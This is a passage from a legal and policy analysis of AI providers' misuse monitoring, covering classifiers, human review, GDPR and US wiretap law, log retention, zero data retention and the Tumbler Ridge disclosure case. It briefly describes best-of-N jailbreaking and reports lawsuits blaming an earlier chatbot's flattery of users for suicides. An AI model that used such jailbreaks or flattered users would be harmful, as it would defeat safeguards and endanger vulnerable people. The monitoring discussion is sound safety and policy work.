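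*Human review of flagged conversations.* If staff read everything the classifier flags, they will read more than a thousand innocent conversations for each real case. A second, slower model could reread the flagged conversations first. If it removed 99% of the false alarms and kept eight of the nine real cases, staff would read about 108 conversations a day instead of 10,000. This would greatly reduce the intrusion. The second filter is not strictly "just as effective", because it loses a case, but reviewers reading 10,000 conversations a day would probably miss more than one. Human review also protects users, since it can correct a false alarm before the provider closes an account. Reviewers should see the relevant passages first, and the account holder's name only if they confirm the alarm.

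*Human review of random conversations.* For rare misuse, reading 10,000 random conversations a day would turn up one real case about every hundred days. The classifier would have missed only a tenth of those cases, so the provider would wait nearly three years for its first evidence of a miss. Invented test prompts measure the classifier far better and expose nobody's conversations. Reading conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold is also easier to defend than random review. Random review makes more sense for common abuses such as spam, where a few thousand conversations can show how much a filter misses. Asking volunteers for their conversations would be a poor substitute, because spammers are unlikely to volunteer.

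### The UK's recognised legitimate interests

In the UK, the opponent's claims about crime prevention and balance largely no longer apply. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of "recognised legitimate interests" to the UK's version of the GDPR. A private company that processes data for one of these interests does not have to weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. The list includes detecting, investigating or preventing crime, protecting national and public security, responding to emergencies and safeguarding vulnerable people.

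The processing must still be necessary, so reading random conversations to look for people developing biological weapons would fail in the UK as well. Scoring everyone's conversations for the same purpose should pass easily, because developing a biological weapon is a serious crime. For rules that go beyond the criminal law, such as a ban on sexual role-play between adults, the provider would have to pass the ordinary test.

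The UK's approach gives a small company more certainty, but its drawback is that the company never has to weigh its own interest against those of innocent users. The company may still have to assess the risks to those users in writing, because Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, including large-scale processing of special category data. A provider that serves both the UK and the EU gains little, since it has to carry out the balancing test for its EU users anyway.

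### Health data and suspicions of crime

Article 9 forbids processing special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. Following *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the EDPB treats data as sensitive if someone could infer sensitive information from them, whether or not the controller intends to. If a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item makes the whole set sensitive.

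Chat logs almost certainly contain special category data. In a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users, Tran, Lu and colleagues found that nearly half had discussed health topics. On a strict reading of the GDPR, a provider would therefore need an Article 9 exception to score even one day's traffic for misuse.

Two of the exceptions come close to applying. Explicit consent could cover what users reveal about themselves, but not what they reveal about others, such as the three patients in the Lyon example. Users can also withdraw their consent. The other exception covers a "substantial public interest". Preventing a biological attack surely qualifies, but the exception requires an EU or national law that permits the processing and contains safeguards. The AI Act includes a provision of this kind for detecting bias in high-risk systems, but not for detecting misuse.

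A provider could reply that the strict reading goes too far, because it would also forbid a chatbot from answering someone's question about their mother's dementia. Regulators have tolerated such answers for years. This is a good reason to doubt the strict reading, but it does not give the provider a legal exception to rely on.

A better reply draws on *GC and Others* (2019), in which the Court of Justice considered how the ban applies to search engines, which inevitably index sensitive pages. The court held that the ban binds a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means once someone asks it to remove a link. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne used similar reasoning when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. The analogy between a search engine and a biological-weapons classifier is plausible, because the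 classifier is not designed to detect health data and can discard nearly everything it processes. But a provider has more control over its classifier than a search engine has over the web, and no EU court appears to have accepted the analogy for private conversations. The analogy is weakest for a classifier that detects signs of suicide risk, because that classifier is designed to find health data.

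Legislation would be the cleanest solution. The member states' version of the Digital Omnibus would permit some use of sensitive data in operating AI systems, but this will help only if the final text covers misuse detection. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 already contains a suitable rule, which lets a company process sensitive data to prevent or detect unlawful acts if asking for consent would defeat the purpose and the processing serves a substantial public interest.

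Article 10 creates a similar problem for data about criminal convictions and offences. A company may process such data only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. A flag that reads "suspected attempt to build a weapon" may well fall under this rule, although it is less clear how much suspicion is enough. Recording that a user "asked how to make a virus more transmissible, contrary to the usage policy" is safer and more accurate, but the new wording would not help if it still amounted to an accusation of crime.

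National laws differ. Dutch law, for example, permits a company to process data about offences when this protects the company or its staff. While a provider can use this to look for people who defraud it, the provision is of little use for finding people who might attack strangers.

### Training on conversations, and Project Lily

A provider that has collected conversations for safety needs a separate lawful basis to train models on them. The training must also be compatible with the original purpose, unless the users consent or a law permits the change. Under Article 6(4), compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context in which the provider collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for people and the safeguards.

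Using confirmed misuse to improve the misuse classifier should usually be compatible with the purpose of the original scan, because both aim to prevent misuse. Training the main model to refuse such requests is only slightly harder to justify. Training the next commercial model to write better emails is much harder to justify, particularly if the provider defended the original scan by citing how serious a biological attack would be. The provider can avoid the compatibility test by announcing training as a separate purpose from the start, but it must then justify that purpose separately. In an example based on *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the EDPB says that users of an advertising-funded social network cannot reasonably expect the company to use their detailed profiles for product improvement.

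In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Some conversations contained sensitive personal information. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal details first, but it acknowledged that some get through. A person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

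Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. The summary sometimes shows earlier uses and roughly where the user may live, which may be enough to identify them. OpenAI warns on its page about its filter that the software can miss uncommon identifiers.

Project Lily is a quality programme, so its legality has little bearing on misuse monitoring. It does have a safety element, because contractors were teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less, and several lawsuits blame an earlier model's flattery for users' suicides. Reading ordinary conversations is also more useful for reducing flattery than for finding weapons requests, since flattery is common enough to appear in a modest sample. Compared with random review for biological weapons, the programme probably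 has a stronger argument that reading conversations is necessary, but a weaker one that users would expect it.

OpenAI's clearest difficulty is transparency. Under the SRB ruling, it had to tell users about the contractors who would receive their conversations when it collected them, even if the contractors cannot identify anyone. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not answer when asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page after the story appeared. A help page that few users open is weak evidence that they expected human readers. Google's Gemini has a line about human review, and Anthropic says it reviews conversations for model improvement only if users turn that setting on.

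Contractors at other companies sometimes see more than OpenAI's apparently do. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may access certain personal information under its published policies.

### Confidential communications in the EU

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 separately protects the confidentiality of communications. Nobody except the users may listen to, store or monitor them without the users' consent, unless a law permits it. A provider cannot rely on legitimate interests instead. Since December 2020 the directive has covered messaging apps, webmail and internet calls.

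That extension created a problem for companies that voluntarily scanned messages for child sexual abuse material. Until then, only the GDPR had governed the scanning. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption while legislators negotiated a permanent law, and it later extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

They did not finish in time. The European Commission proposed another extension, to April 2028. In March 2026 Parliament offered a shorter and narrower one. Companies could have searched for grooming or previously unknown images only in targeted cases, after someone had made a concrete report, according to Parliament's summary, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. Talks with the member states failed. EDRi's *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) blames the member states and the Commission for refusing to change their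 positions on safeguards. Parliament then rejected the extension on 26 March by 311 votes to 228, according to a later European Parliament summary (2026).

The exemption lapsed eight days later. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap nevertheless said they would continue their voluntary measures, as apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026) reported. In July Parliament and the member states agreed on a replacement that lasts until 3 April 2028. It excludes end-to-end encrypted services, a change that came from Parliament, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

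The replacement lifts only the ePrivacy ban, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian page that reproduces the regulation's recitals. Companies still need a lawful basis under the GDPR, and they must use the least intrusive technology available. Software that scans text may look for patterns that indicate abuse but must not be able to deduce the substance of a message. A misuse classifier built on a language model would have trouble meeting that condition, because it works by interpreting what people write.

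Most chatbot conversations probably fall outside these rules. EU telecoms law defines an interpersonal communications service as one that enables an exchange between a finite number of persons, who choose the recipients. In a chatbot conversation, the user is usually the only person. If this is right, the GDPR alone governs voluntary scanning by chatbot providers, as it did for messaging companies before December 2020.

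Features that connect people, such as the group chats ChatGPT has offered since late 2025, are different because users communicate with each other as well as with the model. The directive would cover these exchanges unless the group feature is only a minor addition to another service. The July exemption would then not allow the provider to scan for biological weapons misuse, because it covers only child sexual abuse. The provider would need every participant's consent or a national law that permits the scanning. It could argue that participants also address their messages to its model, but that argument is untested.

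Moving the classifier onto the user's phone would not avoid the directive, which also requires consent for reading information on someone's device unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested.

### American wiretap law

In the United States, a provider that reads conversations must comply with federal limits on interception, mainly the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) lists the most important exceptions: consent, the ordinary course of business, the protection of the provider's rights and property, and emergency disclosures. Companies usually seek consent through their privacy policies, although lawyers often question whether that is enough.

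Unlike a telephone company, a chatbot provider can also argue that it is a party to the conversation. Federal law permits a party to a communication to record it, unless the party does so to commit a crime or tort. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is addressing OpenAI's own system, so OpenAI is plausibly a party. The law also exempts a provider's access to communications stored on its own service, which makes reviewing a log easier to justify than intercepting messages in transit. The statute bars companies that serve the public from randomly monitoring voice calls except for quality checks, but this rule does not apply to text.

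State law is riskier. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. The most relevant suits concern AI that one company supplies to another. In *Ambriz v Google*, people who had called Verizon and other companies alleged that Google had used its software to listen to and analyse their calls. In February 2025 a federal court allowed the case to proceed. It reasoned that Google could be an outside eavesdropper if it was able to use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models, even if the callers could not show that it had done so.

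Under this reasoning, AI companies could be penalised for monitoring misuse. Suppose a shop builds its customer service chat on an AI company's model, and a customer thinks she is talking to the shop. If the AI company only generates replies, it resembles a tape recorder that the shop operates. If it also scans the conversation for threats and keeps a record for itself, it looks more like a third party listening in. The AI company could give up the right to use the conversation, but it would then lose its safety log. The better solution is for the shop to tell customers, before they type anything, that the AI company may monitor the chat. The notice costs almost nothing, but the AI company has to rely on thousands of business customers to display it.

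## Storage limitation: how long safety logs may be kept

A provider that may lawfully scan a conversation still has to decide when to delete it. Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, that depends on why the provider holds the data. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the provider has to choose one it can justify. It may keep the data longer if it applies safeguards and uses them only for archiving in the public interest, scientific research or statistics.

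The Court of Justice of the EU applied this rule strictly in *Digi* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, copied customer data into a test database to repair a fault, then forgot to delete it. A hacker found the copy more than a year later. The Court held that Digi could keep the copy only as long as the testing and repair required, even though it had collected the data lawfully. The same rule applies when an engineer exports flagged conversations to debug a misuse classifier.

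People can also ask for deletion before the period ends. Article 17 gives them this right if, for example, the controller no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. It also applies if they withdraw the consent that the controller relied on, or if they object and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. The controller may refuse if it needs the data for one of these purposes:

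- exercising freedom of expression and information
- complying with a legal obligation under EU or member state law, or carrying out a public task
- protecting public health
- archiving, research or statistics that deletion would seriously impair
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims

Preventing misuse is not on the list, but a provider rarely needs it to be. If a user who asked about nerve agents objects to the record and wants it deleted, the provider's reasons for keeping it will usually override the objection. They probably would not if the provider already knows the flag is a false alarm.

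### What providers keep

Providers of consumer chatbots usually keep ordinary chats until the user deletes them, because the history is part of the service. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company erases a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or needs it for security or legal reasons. xAI (2025), the maker of Grok, gave the same period with similar exceptions. Anthropic is unusual in publishing how long it keeps records of suspected misuse. It keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?* page. Google deletes ordinary Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. But according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), it keeps chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

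AI providers usually keep data from API use for a fixed period of 30 days. OpenAI applies this period to abuse-monitoring logs, which can include classifier outputs as well as prompts. Anthropic (*How long do you store my organization's data?*) and Grok's maker, now called SpaceXSI (*Security*), apply it to ordinary API traffic. Mistral adopted the same period in May 2024 (Open Terms Archive, *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days*, 2024). Google keeps Gemini API data longer, for 55 days (*Abuse monitoring*). On Google Cloud, its service for larger businesses, Google logs prompts to most of its own models only if a classifier flags them (*Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*).

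| Service | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Flagged content | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer for security reasons, no limit given | No period given |
| Claude apps, Anthropic | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years |
| Gemini app, Google | 18 months by default, 72 hours for temporary chats | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed them | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed it | No period given |
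| Grok app, xAI | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer for safety reasons, no limit given | No period given |
| OpenAI API, OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Not applicable | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Up to 30 days, in the same log |
| Claude API, Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Not applicable | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years |
| Gemini API, Google | 55 days | Not applicable | No separate period given | No period given |
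| Google's main models, Google Cloud | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Not applicable | Up to 90 days | No period given |
| Grok API, SpaceXSI | 30 days | Not applicable | No separate period given | No period given |
| Mistral API, Open Terms Archive | 30 days | Not applicable | No separate period given | No period given |

Seven years is the hardest of these periods to justify. Anthropic applies it whenever an automated system flags a chat as a violation, whether or not a person has confirmed the flag. For rare kinds of misuse, most flags may be false alarms. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA could not keep records of discharged debts for three years when the public insolvency register kept them for only six months. Anthropic can reply that no official register of misuse exists and that old scores help show a pattern. This is a reasonable argument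 for keeping scores from confirmed violations, but a schedule that deleted unconfirmed scores much sooner would be easier to defend.

The GDPR lets a company publish its criteria for deciding how long to keep data instead of a fixed period. But if a policy makes an open-ended exception for "security", a user cannot tell whether the company will keep a flagged chat for two months or ten years.

### Twelve requests in 180 days

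Suppose a user working on a harmful project sends 12 suspicious requests, one every 15 days, and none is alarming enough to be flagged on its own. A 30-day log holds about two of them at a time, so neither a classifier nor a reviewer can assess the project as a whole. The last request comes 165 days after the first, so the log would have to cover nearly six months to hold all 12.

Two requests are also weak evidence, because innocent people make similar ones. Suppose an ordinary biology researcher makes one such request every 60 days on average, at random times. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting random events, then gives the number of researchers whom the provider could not distinguish from the suspicious user by counting requests:

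| Length of log | Suspicious user's requests in it | Innocent researchers, out of 100,000, with at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 | about 9,000 |
| 90 days | 6 | about 450 |
| 180 days | 12 | about 7 |

In this example, keeping logs for longer lets the provider detect more misuse and send fewer innocent people's conversations to reviewers. Real figures would be less favourable, because researchers' questions cluster around projects and some researchers ask far more than others. Keeping logs for longer also greatly increases the privacy risk. A provider that handles 10 million conversations a day would hold 300 million in a 30-day log and 1.8 billion in a 180-day log. Almost all of them would be harmless, and a hacker could steal any of them.

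To justify keeping logs for six months, a provider would need evidence that slow projects like this one really occur. It could check how old the oldest useful record was in each confirmed case. However, a provider that deletes everything after 30 days will never find a useful record that is 100 days old, so it would first have to keep a limited set of logs for longer as a trial.

### Zero data retention

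Many businesses want zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and began keeping their traffic for 30 days. It did so despite existing agreements with several enterprise customers, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

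Anthropic's reason for retaining conversations was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic said its staff could read retained conversations only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and that a tamper-proof log would record each access.

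Customers objected to the retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. The claim about the GDPR is too broad, because a 30-day log with a stated safety purpose and tight access controls is probably lawful under the storage limitation principle. Professional secrecy and client contracts are likely to be bigger obstacles for many of these firms.

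OpenAI took a different approach in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system. In both, the customer can hold the log on infrastructure it controls while the provider's software searches it for misuse.

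The storage limitation principle still applies when the customer holds the log, and the customer then shares responsibility for choosing a retention period it can justify. Customer-held logs protect better against misuse by outsiders than against misuse by the customer itself. Anthropic's system sends flags to the customer's own staff, who will want to know about stolen credentials but may ignore a flag about their own project. OpenAI also receives a limited signal of the type of risk, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. Separate logs may also make it harder to connect requests that one person makes through several customers' accounts.

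For now, Anthropic still stores data from its most capable Claude models for 30 days by default. Its *Covered Models* lists six of these models and offers eligible customers a temporary exception for the Fable models. At other providers, the exclusions from zero data retention are mostly features that cannot work without stored data. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives several examples, and also states that customers need OpenAI's approval to use OpenAI's main models without logging. Mistral reviews each API customer's reasons for requesting zero data retention, according to its *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)?*.

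| Provider | Models and features that exclude zero data retention |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, by default |
| OpenAI | Stored conversations, files, batches, fine-tuning and agents, and any model that OpenAI makes ineligible for a particular customer |
| Google Cloud | Answers based on Google Search (3 days) or Google Maps (30 days), and the Deep Research agent (7 days) |
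| SpaceXSI | Stored files, document collections, batches and server-side conversation history |
| Mistral AI | The whole of Le Chat, its consumer chatbot |

Zero data retention also has exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also withdraw the option for a model if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must notify the customer in advance. In one form of withdrawal, it keeps only the content that its classifiers flag, which fits data minimisation much better than storing everything.

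Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether a company has kept a promise to delete data. In one test, the coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Its maker deleted the customer data the tool had collected, but Axios noted that it was still unclear how customers could verify the deletion.

### Text, scores or hashes

A provider can keep different records for different periods. Raw text is both the most useful record and the most intrusive. With it, a reviewer can see whether the 12 requests were for writing a thesis or building a weapon, and an improved classifier can score the requests again.

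The provider could delete the text of each request after 30 days and keep only the date, account, topic and score. This would be enough to notice 12 borderline biology requests in 180 days. But nobody could then check whether the scores were right, and a user who wanted to dispute them would have no evidence to cite. Scores are less intrusive to store than text, but they are a poor basis for a ban unless the provider still has some of the text.

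A hashed identifier contains nothing about the requests. It only helps the provider recognise a banned user who returns, so the provider can justify keeping it for as long as the ban lasts. It doesn't help detect the user in the example, whom nobody has caught yet.

Google uses another kind of record for its restricted cybersecurity model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). According to Google Cloud, its software turns prompts into anonymised "shingles", which in computing usually means short, overlapping fragments of text. Comparing fragments is a good way to find hundreds of near-identical prompts, as in best-of-N jailbreaking, but it would probably miss 12 requests worded differently from one another.

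The best schedule probably combines these records. A provider could keep all text for 30 days, borderline text for 180 days, and confirmed violations for longer. If one conversation in a hundred is borderline, the 180-day log holds 18 million conversations instead of 1.8 billion, and still includes all 12 requests if the classifier rated each one borderline. The provider could keep aggregated reports like Clio's indefinitely if they are anonymous, but they would not identify this user.

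### Laws that require logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Article 19), and so must deployers, the organisations that use the systems (Article 26(6)). These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

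Keeping logs for six months would be long enough to capture all 12 requests, but the Act gives a general chatbot provider little support for keeping prompts that long. The possibility of misuse does not by itself make a chatbot high-risk, and a log of "events" need not contain the full text of prompts.

The AI Act's logging rules do not conflict with the GDPR, because both six-month minimums apply unless data protection law provides otherwise. The Act gives companies a purpose and a legal obligation for keeping the logs it covers, so a company can refuse a user's request to erase those logs before the six months are up. A company that wants to keep them longer must justify that itself.

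In the United States, HIPAA's Security Rule requires the organisations it covers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. They must also keep compliance documents for six years. Many keep audit logs for the same period, although the rule does not clearly require it. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires non-bank financial companies, such as mortgage lenders, to log what authorised users do with customer information. It sets no retention period for those logs, but it requires companies to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless they have a business or legal reason to keep it.

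Both American rules exist to catch people who misuse records, so they justify logging who opened a patient's file and when, but they do not require anyone to store prompts to detect misuse of a model. A US company that applies these rules to European patients' data would normally have to rely on legitimate interests under the GDPR. It can usually comply with both the American rules and the GDPR by logging access without copying the content.

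### The New York Times order

Courts can override a deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, because deleted chats might contain evidence for the newspaper and other plaintiffs. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) dismisses the claim about evidence as speculation and calls the newspaper's demand an overreach that conflicts with the company's promises to users.

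The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and API customers without zero data retention. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that, after users complained, OpenAI confirmed it was preserving even deleted and temporary chats under the order. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, and customers with zero data retention had no stored content to preserve. OpenAI moved the data to a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

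OpenAI appealed to the district judge, who upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. OpenAI says it still stores limited data from April to September 2025 because the Times wants it kept, but no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The dispute then turned to chats in OpenAI's ordinary logs. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations, and the district judge upheld this in January 2026.

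While the preservation order lasted, OpenAI could not rely on the GDPR's legal-obligation basis, because neither a US court order nor a US statute supplies it. OpenAI instead needed to rely on its legitimate interest in obeying the court and on the legal-claims exception to the right to erasure. That exception plausibly covers chats that reproduce newspaper articles, but it is much harder to apply to every deleted conversation in Europe.

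The case gives providers a reason to keep less data. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that paying customers might switch to providers whose retention policies "aren't subverted by this court order". A provider that keeps logs for 180 days to catch weapons developers also creates evidence that lawyers in copyright, divorce and employment cases can ask for.

### Canada's findings on ChatGPT

OpenAI had a deletion schedule by the time the New York court overrode it, but the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without a retention policy for the personal information it used to develop and run its models. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta established this in a joint investigation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, May 2026), found that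 OpenAI was still writing the policy while the regulators gathered evidence.

OpenAI had set retention periods for some data by then. It deleted the data of closed accounts within 30 days, with exceptions for fraud and legal matters. It kept conversations used for training for up to three years, after filtering out identifiers and separating the conversations from accounts. But it had no deletion schedule for the raw text it had collected from the web. OpenAI argued that it needed this text to repeat training runs, audit the data's effects and improve its filters. The regulators pointed out that the text probably included pages that their owners had since corrected or removed, and that such large datasets attract hackers.

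OpenAI disagreed with the findings, but it adopted a formal deletion policy and a schedule for customer data. It said that once it no longer needs a dataset for training or for repeating experiments, it locks the dataset in an archive that few employees can open. It keeps the dataset only as a historical benchmark, for example to show that past research was valid.

The federal commissioner accepted that this may be reasonable for datasets that OpenAI collects lawfully in future, under four conditions. OpenAI must prevent developers from using the archive to build models, and move each dataset there as soon as it is no longer needed for development. It must also continue to respect people's rights over the data, and regularly review whether it still needs each dataset. OpenAI agreed, and promised to report on its controls within six months. The commissioner therefore called the retention complaint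 "conditionally resolved".

Quebec's regulator concluded that OpenAI's new practice still broke the province's private-sector privacy law, and recommended anonymising the data. The law requires a company to destroy or anonymise personal information once it has achieved the purpose of collecting it. OpenAI argued that it had disclosed a purpose that covered keeping the data. The regulator replied that OpenAI should have specifically told users about continued model development and historical benchmarks when it collected their information, and that giving people retention periods on request was not enough. British Columbia and Alberta also left the overall case unresolved, but over consent to web scraping, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*.

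Safety teams similarly want to keep old flagged conversations to test new classifiers. Quebec's finding suggests that a provider should name this purpose in its privacy notice from the start. Invented test conversations would avoid the problem, though they may resemble real misuse less closely.

The Canadian regulators also expect companies to keep some data for a minimum period. People need enough time to request their information, particularly after a company has made a decision about them. If a provider bans a user and deletes the conversation the next day, it destroys the evidence the user needs to appeal.

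### Could a state order providers to log every prompt?

A government that considered 30 days too short might order providers to store everyone's prompts for a year. In the EU, such a law would very probably be invalid. The Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected similar laws about telephone and internet records:

- In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that made telecoms companies keep data about everyone's communications, but not their content, for between six months and two years.
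- In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that national laws could not require such general storage to fight crime either. States could order targeted storage to fight serious crime.
- In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed general storage for a limited time if a state faces a genuine and serious threat to national security, with review by a court or independent body. It also allowed states to require general storage of IP addresses to fight serious crime.
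- In *SpaceNet* (2022), it rejected a German law that had cut the periods to ten weeks for traffic data and four weeks for location data.

These judgments interpret the ePrivacy Directive, which probably does not cover a conversation between one person and a chatbot. But the Court based them on the rights to privacy, data protection and free expression in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and it would very likely test a law on chatbot logs against the same rights. Prompts are also more revealing than the records in those cases, because they are the content of the conversation, including people's questions about their illnesses and marriages. Since the Court did not accept the retention of traffic data for ten weeks, it is unlikely to accept the retention of prompts for a year.

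A credible threat of a biological attack would give a government its best argument for ordering companies to keep all users' logs. But the Court has applied the national security exception only to data about communications, and has refused to extend it to even the most serious ordinary crime. An order to preserve the logs of particular suspects would be much safer legally. The judgments do not directly limit the logs a company chooses to keep for itself, which the GDPR governs.

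A logging law would have a better chance of being upheld in the United States. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes banks keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto points out that the government needed legal process to obtain the records, that the law covered specific categories of transaction, and that the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. A law that made AI providers keep only requests matching defined signs of catastrophic misuse would share these features.

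A law covering every prompt would be more vulnerable to constitutional challenge because of *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. Lower courts have since considered how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid the collection. de Mello Barreto argues that conversations with AI can directly expose intimate thoughts, but concedes that people still choose to type each question. On this analysis, blanket monitoring could be "constitutionally suspect". However, *Carpenter* restricted police access to the records and did not stop phone companies from storing them. A law that made providers store prompts, but let the government read them only with a warrant, would meet much of that objection. Opponents could still argue that compulsory storage deters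 people from asking lawful questions, which would raise a First Amendment free speech issue.

American investigators already have a narrower tool under the Stored Communications Act. They can require a provider to preserve its existing records about a particular account for 90 days while they seek a warrant or other legal process, and can extend this by another 90 days. This does not recover records the provider has already deleted, so if investigators learned of the user in the example on day 180, a provider with a 30-day log could preserve only the last one or two of the 12 requests.

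## Disclosure: when a provider may warn police or other developers

When a provider finds a dangerous conversation in its logs, a law may permit it to tell someone outside the company, require it to do so, or let a court or regulator order it to hand the conversation over. Most privacy statutes permit disclosure in emergencies or to report crimes. But few laws require an AI provider to report a user who seems dangerous, so in most cases the provider decides whether to call the police.

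The 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is the most important case so far. OpenAI had banned the shooter months earlier without telling the police, and has since been in court over both its silence and the chats themselves.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

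OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks later. O'Leary (2026) wrote that the reviewers had looked for "credible and imminent planning" of violence and found none. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* gives the company's test as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had relaxed this test. Its reviewers now consider that a user may be about to commit violence even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing in a chat, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today. Global News asked when the rules had changed and got no answer. If OpenAI relaxed the test before February, it could have applied the new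 version to accounts it had already banned. In March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to apply the new test to every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

The letter also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police. OpenAI promised to improve the system and set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

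### Lawsuits and orders for the chats

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in a California federal court in April (Sagan, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge victims' families sue OpenAI*). Thirty more suits followed in September (The Guardian, 2026). British Columbia also sued the company that month, alleging negligence. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*), but no court has tested this allegation.

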